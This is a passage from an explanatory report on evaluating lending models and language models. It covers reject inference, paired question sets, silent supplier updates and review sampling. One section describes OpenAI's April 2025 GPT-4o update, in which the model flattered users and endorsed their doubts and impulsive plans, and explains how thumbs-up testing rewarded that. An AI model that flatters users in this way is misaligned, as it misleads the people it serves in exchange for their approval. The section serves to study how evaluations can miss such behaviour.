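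Weighting also requires that the lender's records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Suppose an underwriter turns down an applicant because his payslip looks forged, but records only "declined". Weighting would treat him like approved applicants with the same income and credit score, most of whom had genuine payslips, and would make the declined group look safer than it is. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded factors leads to misleading evaluations. A fully automated lender can meet this requirement more easily because it can store every input its model used.

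Weighting costs almost nothing and puts no one into debt. But its results for groups that the lender seldom approved in the past are based on a handful of people, and these are often the groups for whom a fair assessment matters most. In the Kozodoi study, the weighted estimates of the AUC missed the true value by 0.128, slightly more than the 0.123 from ignoring rejected applicants.

A more cautious analyst can report a range. Mansouri limits how far the odds of default may differ between observed and hidden cases with the same recorded characteristics. Suppose approved applicants default at 10%, and the odds of default among similar declined applicants may be anywhere from half to twice as high. The hidden default rate then lies between 5.3% and 18.2%. The lender breaks even at 16.7%, which is inside that range, so the lender cannot tell whether lending to the declined applicants would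 be profitable. If the odds can differ by a factor of at most 1.5, the upper end falls to 14.3% and the loans look profitable. The lender cannot determine the right limit from the data, so someone who knows how past decisions were made has to defend the choice. Some similar applicants must also have received loans, or there is no observed rate to start from.

### Guessing the missing outcomes

Reject inference fills in outcomes for declined applicants and then uses them as if they were real. In a simple version, analysts train a model on approved loans, score the declined applicants with it, and label those above a chosen risk as defaulted and the rest as repaid. They then retrain on the enlarged data. A variant called parcelling sorts declined applicants into bands by score and assigns defaults at random within each band. The analyst chooses the default rate for each band, usually setting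 it higher than the rate among approved borrowers with the same scores.

The weakness is that a model trained on approved borrowers has to make predictions about people unlike them. *AI-BAAM*, the Malaysian system for small-business loans, is an example of circular checking. Its developers scored rejected applicants with a model trained on approved ones, and none came out as low-risk. They took this as a sign that the rejections were well founded and that the scorecard could be extended to new kinds of applicants. But nobody had observed whether the rejected businesses would have repaid, so the result shows only that the model agrees with the earlier decisions.

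Kozodoi and colleagues tested several methods on loans that Monedo had approved at random. For each resulting model, they measured the share of bad loans among the applicants it ranked safest, averaged over acceptance rates of 20% to 40%.

| How the lender treats rejected applicants in training | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|
| Ignores them | 23.9% |
| Labels them all as bad | 31.4% |
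| Parcelling | 24.0% |
| Weights the accepted applicants instead | 23.5% |
| Labels only selected ones, in several rounds | 22.1% |

The researchers developed the last method themselves. It leaves out rejected applicants who differ too much from the accepted ones and those so similar that they add little information. A simple model then labels only the cases it is most confident about, and a more powerful model is trained on the result. The gain of 1.8 percentage points is useful, but the researchers call reject inference a hard problem with modest potential.

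Guessed outcomes worked better for evaluating a model than for training one. The researchers took each rejected applicant's risk from an older scorecard, drew a random outcome with that probability, calculated the model's AUC, and averaged the result over many repetitions. On the Monedo data, the estimate differed from the true AUC by only 0.011. The paper suggests that using this method to decide how many applicants to accept could raise a lender's profit by about 8%, though this depends on assumed loan sizes and interest rates. The test also covered only one lender, where three of the researchers worked at the time.

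Two findings from 2026 are less encouraging. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 credit applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. Its author, who helped analyse the same data in 2013 using a statistical form of reject inference, now concludes that the data do not identify what the method was supposed to correct. The paper also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that when a lender repeatedly retrains its model on guessed outcomes, accuracy can rise while recall, the share of real defaulters the model catches, collapses. This can happen because defaults are rare. If 5% of borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is 95% accurate but catches no defaulters.

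In payment fraud, *SR-Fraud* (2026) uses a stand-in for the missing outcomes of blocked payments when it decides which kinds of payment to stop blocking. In a replay where the true labels were also available, the system released the same group of payments whether it used the stand-in or the true labels. Compared with a fixed model, the share of fraud caught rose by 12.3 percentage points with the stand-in and 15.0 with the true labels. The stand-in was good enough to set a rule for a group, but the paper does not claim that the stand-in shows which individual blocked payments were genuine.

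Reject inference is cheap and exposes no customer to the risks of a loan. But it is ethically problematic because it can record a default against someone who never had the chance to repay. If past underwriters wrongly refused people from one district, a method that assumes rejected applicants are bad risks trains the next model to refuse them too.

### Comparing lenient and strict officers

When loan officers make the decisions, some approve more applicants than others. If the lender assigns applications to officers at random, the lenient officers' loans show what would have happened to some of the applicants whom strict officers declined.

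Lakkaraju and colleagues built a test called contraction on this idea, and tried it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. Suppose a lenient officer approves 800 of 1,000 applicants, and a strict one approves 600 of another 1,000, and 36 of those 600 default. The model ranks the lenient officer's 800 borrowers by risk and removes the riskiest 200. If 30 of the remaining 600 defaulted, the model has done better than the strict officer at the same approval rate. The lender made all 800 loans, so their outcomes are known. But no one knows whether the 200 applicants the lenient officer refused would have defaulted, so the test can assess only decisions stricter than hers.

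Kleinberg and colleagues applied this reasoning to judges' bail decisions in 2018. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a British lender that made short-term loans at very high interest. The study covers 45,507 applications and 254 examiners. A rotation system assigned first-time applicants to examiners without regard to their files. Foreign-born applicants went only to examiners of the same background, so the researchers compared examiners within those groups.

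Such data also show how profitable borderline loans are. Suppose a lenient examiner lends to 700 of 1,000 applicants and earns £190,000 in total, while a strict one lends to 600 of 1,000 and earns £170,000. The 100 extra loans brought in £20,000, or £200 each. The £200 figure is correct only if the examiner affects profit solely through the decision to lend, and the lenient examiner would approve everyone the strict one approves. The second condition fails if the "lenient" examiner is generous to shop workers but hard on the self-employed. Dobbie and colleagues used these methods to estimate that the lender would earn over 30% more per applicant if an algorithm trained on long-run profit made its decisions.

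Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used the random assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct an algorithm for the missing outcomes of detained defendants, and report that its predictions became more accurate. Estimating outcomes for defendants whom every judge would detain also requires assuming that the pattern from strict to lenient judges continues beyond the most lenient one.

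Analysing differences that already exist costs little and changes no one's treatment. But a lender would find it hard to justify keeping inconsistent officers for the sake of the data to an applicant who was assigned a strict one. If the champion decides every application, there are no such differences to analyse. The lender could create them by varying the cut-off at random, for example between 8% and 12% estimated risk, but this is still random approval, limited to borderline cases.

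### Outcomes that arrive late

Even an approved loan has no outcome at first. During the lender's twelve-month wait, its newest loans are as uninformative as its refusals.

Bad outcomes also tend to become known before good ones. A borrower who stops paying at once is 90 days overdue within a few months, while one who always pays on time counts as good only after twelve months. If an analyst takes the last six months' lending and keeps only the loans with a settled outcome, every loan left is a default. Comparing loans of the same age avoids this bias, as does survival analysis, which counts each loan for as long as the lender has observed it.

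An early indicator, such as a missed first payment or an account 30 days overdue after three months, shortens the wait but can make the worse model look better. Suppose that 600 of the champion's 30,000 borrowers miss their first payment and 300 of them default, as do 1,200 of the borrowers who paid at first. A challenger halves the number of missed first payments to 300, and 150 of these borrowers default. It looks much better after one month, but if 1,400 of its other borrowers default later, it finishes the year with 1,550 defaults, compared with the champion's 1,500.

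In the American car-loan experiment, the algorithm's lower default rate appeared only after 18 months. At the British lender, by contrast, the early measure led examiners to refuse good customers. Their bonus rose with the number of loans they made and fell with defaults in the first few months. But the lender's profit came largely from customers who borrowed again over the following year or two, and repayment of the first loan explained only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit.

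Dobbie and colleagues found that borderline immigrant applicants earned the lender £566 more in the long run than borderline native-born applicants, and that older applicants earned it £348 more than younger ones. The examiners therefore held both groups to a stricter standard than profit justified. There was no sign of this in early default, the measure on which the bonus was based. A model trained or promoted on early default could repeat the examiners' mistake. The gap would probably be smaller at a lender that makes single loans for a fixed term, since repeat borrowing would matter less to its profit.

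A lender can test an early indicator on finished comparisons by checking whether the model that led after three months also led after twelve. Showing that borrowers who miss a first payment are more likely to default is not enough, since that was true of both models in the example above. A lender with only two or three finished comparisons will learn little from this check and should wait for final outcomes before promoting a challenger.

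## Testing a new language model against the one in use

A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid a loan, but a written reply to a customer may never have an outcome that anyone records. Suppose the lender in the worked example also uses a language model to answer borrowers' messages. A borrower asks whether she can move her April payment to the 20th. The model replies that she can, for a $15 fee, and she doesn't write again. The lender can't tell from her silence whether the fee was correct.

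The same model can also answer the same message differently each time. Part of this variation is deliberate, because the software picks each word at random from those the model rates as likely. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the ratings also shift slightly between identical requests. The supplier's computers process each request in a batch with other customers' requests, and may send identical requests to different hardware.

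Most businesses rent their language model from a supplier, which may change it without telling them. If the model is an agent, it carries out tasks through tools such as the lender's payment system. Its actions then change what happens next, so the lender can't replay old cases through the model as it did with loan applications.

### Question sets and paired grading

The nearest equivalent to a replay for a model that only answers questions is a fixed question set. The lender's staff might collect 500 past messages and have experts list the facts a correct answer to each must contain. Both models then answer all 500, and graders mark the answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

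Two correct replies may have few words in common, so graders should check facts and rules rather than wording. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with industrial plants, recommends using a separate validator's verdict, rather than similarity to the old text, to decide whether to accept an updated model. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small, fixed set of test cases that covers the main tasks and past failures. The business reruns it whenever the supplier, the model version, the instructions or the underlying documents change.

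An average score can hide important faults. In a small manual trial of several Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and others added explanations when told to return only code. Software that expects Python will reject even well-written JavaScript. The lender should therefore count format errors separately and report scores for each type of request.

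Having both models answer the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions the lender needs. Suppose the champion answers 80% of questions correctly and the challenger 84%, as follows:

| | Challenger right | Challenger wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Champion right** | 77% | 3% |
| **Champion wrong** | 7% | 13% |

When both models answer the same questions, neither can do better just by getting easier ones, so about 480 questions are enough. If each model answered its own random sample, the sample-size formula given earlier would require about 1,440 questions per model, or 2,880 in all. Using the same questions saves a great deal of work, because an expert has to prepare each one.

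The saving comes from the variance of the difference between the two scores:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

With separate samples, the covariance is zero and the variance per question is 0.160 + 0.134 = 0.294. With shared questions, the covariance is 0.098, so the variance falls to 0.294 − 2 × 0.098 = 0.098, a third as large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that pairing helps as long as the two models tend to do worse on the same questions, and that even unrelated models usually do.

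Before comparing two models, the lender can compare the champion with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test, comparing two samples of answers from the same model. Suppose the champion's mark changes on 6% of the 480 questions between one run and the next. One run will then often score at least a point higher than the other, so a one-point lead for the challenger means little. Grading several answers to each question and averaging the marks reduces this noise, but only adding questions reduces the uncertainty that comes from which questions are in the set.

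Rewordings of the same question should count as one unit in the analysis, like two loans to the same customer. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small. If the reported standard error is 50% too small, a lead that appears to be two standard errors is actually one.

### Replacing a model that the supplier is retiring

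*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a full comparison at Verint, a company that sells customer-service software. Verint's question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month and relied on Claude 3 Haiku, which was about to be withdrawn. The company faces a withdrawal like this about once a year.

Eleven candidates had passed Verint's checks on privacy, bias, licensing and cost. Verint dropped two because they could not reliably produce the required output format. It then compared the other nine with the old model on public questions and on its own customer-service questions. It counted "I don't know" separately from wrong answers, because it preferred such answers to confident mistakes but could not accept too many of them. A judge model (an AI model that grades another's output) marked the answers. Three people also marked a sample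 without seeing the judge model's marks, so that the analysis could allow for the judge model's errors.

Verint dropped three more models over correctness and one because it was slow. From the remaining five, it chose Qwen3-32B as the main replacement, partly because it was the cheapest and available in every region. On Verint's own questions, the new model's estimated share of correct answers was 9.8 percentage points higher than the old model's, with a 90% interval of 4 to 16 points. The interval is wide because the question set was small. The paper reports 51 questions, although its percentages fit a set of 94.

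Verint's written procedure was to drop any model measurably worse than the old one. In practice, Verint also dropped two models whose estimated scores were slightly higher than the old model's, because it could not be confident that they were better. When the old model is about to become unavailable, a more natural rule would require only that the replacement not be worse by more than a set margin. The stricter rule may have excluded some acceptable candidates.

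A comparison can also be unfair to the challenger if staff have spent two years adjusting the prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each request, to suit the champion. Verint tried rewriting its prompt for another candidate, both by hand and with automated tools, but no version was clearly better on both question sets. The software company Tursio had more trouble, and its first move to a new model version took a couple of months, according to *Prompt Migration* (2025). It now runs a set of test tasks, rewrites the prompts for those that fail and repeats until all pass, which takes a couple of weeks. A team that works this way should keep some questions aside for a final check, because prompts adjusted until they pass one set of tests may do worse on other questions.

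### Testing agents that take actions

Suppose the lender's model can change payment dates itself. In March, a borrower asked the champion if she could pay later. It asked why, she replied that her salary was late, and it moved the payment. When the challenger is given the same opening message, it asks for a payslip instead. The record contains no reply to that request, so the replay cannot continue.

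The lender can instead build a simulation, using a copy of the payment system with invented accounts and a script or another language model to play the borrower. After each conversation, an automatic check tests whether the payment has the right date and fee and whether any other account has changed. Two agents can therefore both pass even if they take different steps. However, a simulated borrower may be clearer and more patient than a real one, and the copied system may never be slow or unavailable. A good result in simulation therefore mainly justifies moving on to the next stage.

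Shadow running an agent requires giving the challenger read-only access, so that it can look up a real borrower's account but not change it. Shadow running can test only one step at a time, because once the champion has replied to the borrower, her next message answers the champion's question rather than the challenger's. The lender therefore doesn't know how the challenger's conversation would have ended.

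A lender can compare the new model with the one in use on live traffic if it assigns each customer, rather than each message, to one model. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a changed prompt 5–10% of traffic, watching response times, errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and restoring the old version if results get worse. Two days is long enough to notice a crash, but it may be too short to discover that the agent has been waiving fees it should have charged.

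Choosing a measure is harder than in lending. Task completion is ambiguous, because a borrower who ends a conversation and doesn't call the helpdesk may have got what she needed or may have given up. Ratings show whether a customer was pleased, but little about why. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), a practitioner who works on legal research says that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is of little use in that field, because an answer can go wrong in several specific ways and the rating doesn't show which.

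### What companies do in practice

Many teams work without most of these methods. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the teams interviewed, 75% had no benchmark set (a collection of tasks with expected outputs) and relied on live A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. In the survey, 39% had compared their agent with a non-agent alternative, such as existing software or staff doing the work, and 26% said they had no meaningful baseline.

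The survey also found that 74% relied on human checking and 52% used a judge model, with many doing both. Only 31 respondents answered this question, so 74% is 23 people. The margin of error would be about 15 percentage points even for a random sample, and this sample wasn't random because the researchers recruited through their own networks and events on AI agents. "Human checking" also includes experts who approve an agent's proposed actions one by one during normal work, which protects customers but doesn't test whether a new version is better than the old one.

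The interviews help explain the shortage of question sets. Regulated fields had little public data, and some teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. Others tailored their agent to each client, so a set made for one client didn't suit the next. Teams could also wait a long time to learn the correct answers. A team whose agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approval learned of mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients. One team kept old models running alongside new ones because upgrades could break the agent's workflow.

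Teams that do collect results often can't act on them. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in early 2025, and 17 described this difficulty. One team accepted a tester's criticism that its chatbot was patronising, but didn't know whether to change the tone of the prompt, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation. At another company, a practitioner asked what would happen if the score for how well answers matched their source documents fell to 0.5, and whether the company would withdraw the product, but nobody answered.

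The second company should have written a promotion rule before the test, as the lender did. The chatbot team needed to find the cause of its problem, which it could do by changing one component at a time and grading the old and new versions on the same questions. This takes many runs when the prompt, the document search and the model all affect each other. Some practitioners said it was easier to start again.

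### When the supplier changes the model

The champion can change during a test. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined the public documents and services of nine model suppliers. All nine offered names for particular versions, but only five documented names that a customer can pin so that requests keep going to the same version. Only two published a list of the versions their general names currently pointed to. DeepSeek's general name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten releases. DeepSeek recorded these in its release notes, but a customer's software would have kept running with no sign of a change.

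Pinning a version helps, but the customer has to trust the supplier to serve that version. Abraham and Bucknall found no supplier that let outsiders verify that the model it served was the one described in its safety report. Six of the nine suppliers had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or contained broader clauses that might discourage it.

Outsiders can detect some changes to a model. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to possible next words. These probabilities vary a little from request to request, but a lasting shift in their average suggests that something has changed. The researchers found about 2.2 likely changes per service per year at the supplier Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training.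 Hourly checks of one model would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

However, only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned these probabilities. The method also can't distinguish a worse model from a harmless change of hardware, so the lender has to rerun its question set to learn whether answers have become worse. A single failure isn't enough evidence that they have. *Test Before You Deploy* reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests an unannounced change by the supplier, but ordinary variation between runs could have produced the same result.

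To compare the champion and challenger, the lender should collect new answers from both on the same day and record the exact version names. If it compares champion answers saved in January with challenger answers from June, the January answers may come from a version of the champion that is no longer in use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Suppliers run their own comparisons before releasing an update, and these can fail too. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the company had run.

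OpenAI first ran the model on fixed question sets in areas such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests mainly covered malicious use and answers in high-stakes situations such as conversations about suicide. Experienced staff also talked to the model. Finally, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in a live A/B test, which tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

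The results on the question sets generally looked good, and users in the live test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, partly in tone and style, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery. OpenAI also had no pre-release test for flattery, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The company had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good measured results, and it chose to launch.

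The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The live test could not have exposed the flattery, because it measured approval and people tend to approve of flattery. Suppose that in a quarter of conversations, a user asks for an opinion on their work or plans. An honest reply gets a thumbs-up 60% of the time and a flattering one 80%. In all other conversations, both models get a thumbs-up 70% of the time. The honest champion scores 67.5% overall and the flattering challenger 72.5%. The challenger wins by five points because it flatters users, and a larger test would only make the lender, or OpenAI, more certain of the wrong conclusion.

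OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new signal in training this version, so the live test partly measured something the model had been trained to increase. In what it calls an early assessment, the company says it believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. It has published no figures from the test, so outsiders cannot tell how large the apparent improvement was.

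For a test to expose sycophancy, someone other than the user has to judge the answer. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the request and rates the reply. A tester could also submit the same business plan twice, once as his own and once as a stranger's, and see whether the model praises it more when he says it is his.

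It is less clear how much weight OpenAI should have given to its testers' unease. Lambert argues that researchers naturally trust measurements over impressions, and can easily believe that hundreds of measurements cover everything. But he also notes that slightly odd models are common and that it is hard to say what is wrong with them. A company that cancelled every update that felt odd to someone would release very few updates. It could instead delay the update until someone has turned the impression into a test, which in this case might have taken days.

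OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first, and announce even small updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help, but only if users tire of flattery.

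### Later failures that suppliers' tests missed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since described two periods in which its tests missed a fall in quality. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers one, August and early September 2025, when three faults in the software that runs the models made some answers worse. One fault sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

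Anthropic had used benchmarks, spot checks and releases to small groups of users. It says the benchmarks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Detection would have been difficult anyway, because a fault that affects 0.8% of requests will affect about four of 500 test questions, and four extra wrong answers are well within normal variation. Anthropic discovered the problem through user complaints, although at first it could not distinguish them from the usual level of complaints. It has promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

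The second period, in March and April 2026, involved the programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster, knowing that this slightly reduced quality, and reversed the decision when users objected. A fault in another change repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch it.

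The third change was an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and found no decline in the evaluations it ran. After complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after release. It now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to use a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that might reduce quality.

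## Choosing which decisions people review

The lender in the worked example makes 50,000 decisions a month but can pay people to review only a few hundred, so the errors they find depend on how the lender picks those decisions.

| How the lender picks decisions | Question it can answer | Errors it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | What share of all decisions is wrong? | Rare faults, and faults in small groups |
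| Stratified sample (a set number from each group) | Which groups get more wrong decisions? | Rare faults, and faults in groups nobody thought to define |
| Risk-based selection | Are the decisions that could do most harm right? | Errors where nobody expected them |
| Low-confidence cases | Which borderline decisions should change? | Confident mistakes |
| Complaints and appeals | Which objections are justified? | Errors that customers don't notice, don't contest or benefit from |

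### Random samples and rare faults

In a simple random sample, every decision has the same chance of selection, so the sample's error rate is an estimate of the overall error rate. If reviewers find 10 wrong decisions among 500, the estimate is 2%, and the true rate is probably between about 1% and 3.6%. About 200 of the 500 will be refusals, for which the lender has no repayment data.

Random samples are much less useful for finding rare faults. If a fault affects a share p of decisions, the chance that n reviewed decisions include at least one affected case is:

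1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects a proportion p of decisions, the chance that a random sample of n decisions includes none of the affected ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose a software update makes the lender's system misread statements from joint bank accounts, and this makes 1 decision in 2,000 wrong, or 25 a month. A random sample of 500 has a 22% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the lender needs to review about 6,000 decisions. At 500 a month this takes a year, by which time the fault has affected 300 applicants.

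Even then, the reviewers may have seen only one example, which they could easily take for an isolated slip. To have a 95% chance of seeing two, they need to review about 9,500 decisions. The formula also holds only if reviewers recognise every error they are shown. If their sensitivity (the share of wrong decisions they recognise) is one half, the lender needs twice as many reviews.

When a sample of n decisions contains no errors, the rule of three puts the true error rate below about 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence. The rule comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for the error rate p. After 500 reviews without an error, the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of its decisions are wrong, which still allows up to 300 wrong decisions a month.

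### Samples from each group

A simple random sample contains few cases from small groups. If 1,000 of the month's applicants are seasonal workers, a sample of 500 will include about ten of them, too few to show whether the champion treats them properly. In a stratified sample, the lender divides its decisions into groups and draws a set number at random from each:

| Applicants | Decisions | Reviewed | Found wrong | Error rate | Estimated wrong decisions |
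|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent employees | 44,000 | 200 | 2 | 1% | 440 |
| Self-employed | 5,000 | 150 | 12 | 8% | 400 |
| Seasonal workers | 1,000 | 150 | 30 | 20% | 200 |
| All | 50,000 | 500 | 44 | | 1,040 |

Reviewers found 44 errors in 500 files, or 8.8%, but this overstates the overall error rate because the lender deliberately reviewed more files from the groups with more errors. To correct for this, it weights each group's error rate by the group's share of all decisions:

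estimated error rate = Σ (Nₕ ÷ N) × (eₕ ÷ nₕ)

Here N is the total number of decisions, Nₕ is the number in group h, nₕ is the number reviewed in that group and eₕ is the number found wrong. The result is 1,040 ÷ 50,000, or about 2.1%. The lender weighted its randomly approved loans the same way. Each employee's file that was reviewed represents 220 decisions, and each seasonal worker's represents about seven.

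The overall estimate is slightly less precise than one from a simple random sample of 500, because the lender reviewed relatively few decisions about employees. But the lender can now estimate the error rate for seasonal workers to within about six percentage points. Stratifying helps only with the groups the lender has chosen. If the champion mishandles people who have recently changed their surname, those people will be scattered across all three groups, and the sample may include only a few of them.

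### Passing or failing a whole batch

When the lender needs a yes or no rather than an estimate, it can use acceptance sampling, in which it passes or fails a whole batch based on a sample, as factory inspectors do. Before the review starts, the lender sets the sample size and the maximum number of errors it will accept. For example, it might hold each batch of 5,000 refusal letters, review 200 at random, and send the batch if no more than four of those are wrong.

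Under this rule, a batch in which 1% of the letters are wrong passes about 95% of the time. A batch with 2% wrong passes 63% of the time, and one with 4% wrong passes only about 10% of the time. A lender that allowed no errors in the 200 letters would stop almost every batch with 4% wrong, but it would also stop 87% of those with 1% wrong. The right limit therefore depends on how much a wrong letter costs compared with checking a batch by hand.

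When a batch fails, staff can read every letter in it or hold it until someone finds the cause. This works only for decisions that can wait. The electrician in the worked example received her loan the same afternoon, so if a batch had failed two weeks later, the lender could only have looked for similar mistakes. A batch that passes will also contain errors. If 2% of the refusals were wrong, about 100 incorrect refusals would go out, minus the few that reviewers had found.

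### Choosing by risk

A lender with few reviewers may prefer to focus on its largest loans, a newly launched product, or applications with inconsistent documents. Reviewers will probably find more errors per hour this way, or more expensive ones. However, the lender can't use the error rate in these files to estimate the rate in the others, and its choice of files depends on where someone already expects errors.

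Banks look for money laundering with software that raises an alert when a customer's transactions exceed a threshold, such as $8,000 in cash deposits within a week. Investigators normally review only customers with alerts, so they find out how many alerts were false but not how many launderers the software missed. Banks therefore also check a random sample of customers just below the threshold, which is called below-the-line testing. Investigators might examine 300 customers with weekly cash deposits of $6,000 to $8,000, ideally mixed in with ordinary alerts so that they don't know which are which.

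If several of the 300 are suspicious, the bank should consider lowering the threshold. If none are, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% for the share of suspicious customers in that band, which could be up to 200 people if the band contains 20,000. The test also can't find launderers outside the band, such as someone who spreads small deposits over ten accounts.

US tax audits show what a random sample can add to risk-based selection. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses most returns for audit because it suspects an error, often using automated rules and risk scores. It also audits a stratified random sample of returns, almost line by line, to learn how accurate returns are in general. These research audits made up about 2% of all audits for 2014.

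Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used both kinds. They first compared audit rates across about 148 million returns for 2014, of which 780,627 had received ordinary audits. The IRS doesn't record race, so they used each taxpayer's name and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the person was Black, and checked the method against voter records from North Carolina. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low and middle incomes. The IRS chose which of these claimants to audit through a largely automated process that did not use race as an input.

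The ordinary audits could not show why the gap existed, because they revealed errors only on returns the IRS had chosen. For this, the researchers used 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014, reweighted to represent all taxpayers. Black claimants tended to underreport more tax than others, but the IRS audited them more often even when the amounts were similar. The researchers then simulated what would happen if the IRS audited the same share of claimants but chose them differently:

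| How claimants are chosen for audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest predicted underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The IRS's selection closely resembled a search for overclaimed credits, which often result from mistakes about which children a taxpayer may claim. The largest sums of unpaid tax came mainly from undeclared business income, and the people who owed them were disproportionately not Black. The evidence about the cause is indirect because the IRS keeps its selection methods confidential, so the researchers had to compare its results with those of their own models. They needed the random audits to make that comparison.

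The IRS has a practical reason for its approach, since auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. A tax authority might reasonably choose the cheaper audits, but it should know which errors and taxpayers it overlooks as a result. The same applies to a lender whose reviewers look mainly for overstated income. They may find it mostly among the self-employed and conclude that the model's errors are concentrated there, while nobody reads the files containing its errors about employees.

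### Confident mistakes

Many businesses send a case to a person when the model is unsure. At the lender, these are the applications whose estimated risk of default is close to the 10% cut-off, where a small change in the estimate would change the decision. Reviewing them makes sense because the model is more likely to be wrong about them.

The same fault can make a decision wrong and give the model high confidence in it. Suppose the software that reads payslips loses a decimal point and turns a monthly income of $3,200.00 into $320,000. The champion then estimates the applicant's risk at 1%, far from the cut-off, so no reviewer sees the file.

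*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) calls cases like this, where the model is highly confident but wrong, "unknown unknowns". In one of its examples, an image classifier trained only on dark dogs and pale cats could label a white dog as a cat with great confidence. The paper points out that confidence scores are of little use for finding such errors. It proposes a bandit method that uses reviewers' earlier verdicts to decide where they should look next.

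Another way to find them is to write explicit checks for results that can't be right. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) tested this on software that detects objects in video. One check flagged objects that flickered in and out of view between frames. The checks found errors where the model's confidence was as high as the 94th percentile, as well as mistakes in labels that people had written. The researchers picked out the most confident errors, so their result shows that such errors exist but not how common they are. A lender could flag any income figure larger than the deposits in the applicant's bank account. This would catch the lost decimal point, but not a fault that nobody had written a check for.

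Drawing some confident cases at random requires no such foresight. Suppose 6,000 of the month's decisions are close to the cut-off and 10% of them are wrong, while 1% of the other 44,000 are wrong. The uncertain cases then contain 600 errors and the confident ones 440. If the lender spends all 500 reviews on uncertain cases, its reviewers can find about 50 errors but will see none of the 440.

If it instead reviews 200 uncertain cases and 300 random confident ones, it can expect to find about 23 errors, fewer than half as many. But it has a 95% chance of finding at least one confident mistake and can estimate how many there are. The random sample should include confident refusals as well as confident approvals.

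### Michigan's automated fraud findings

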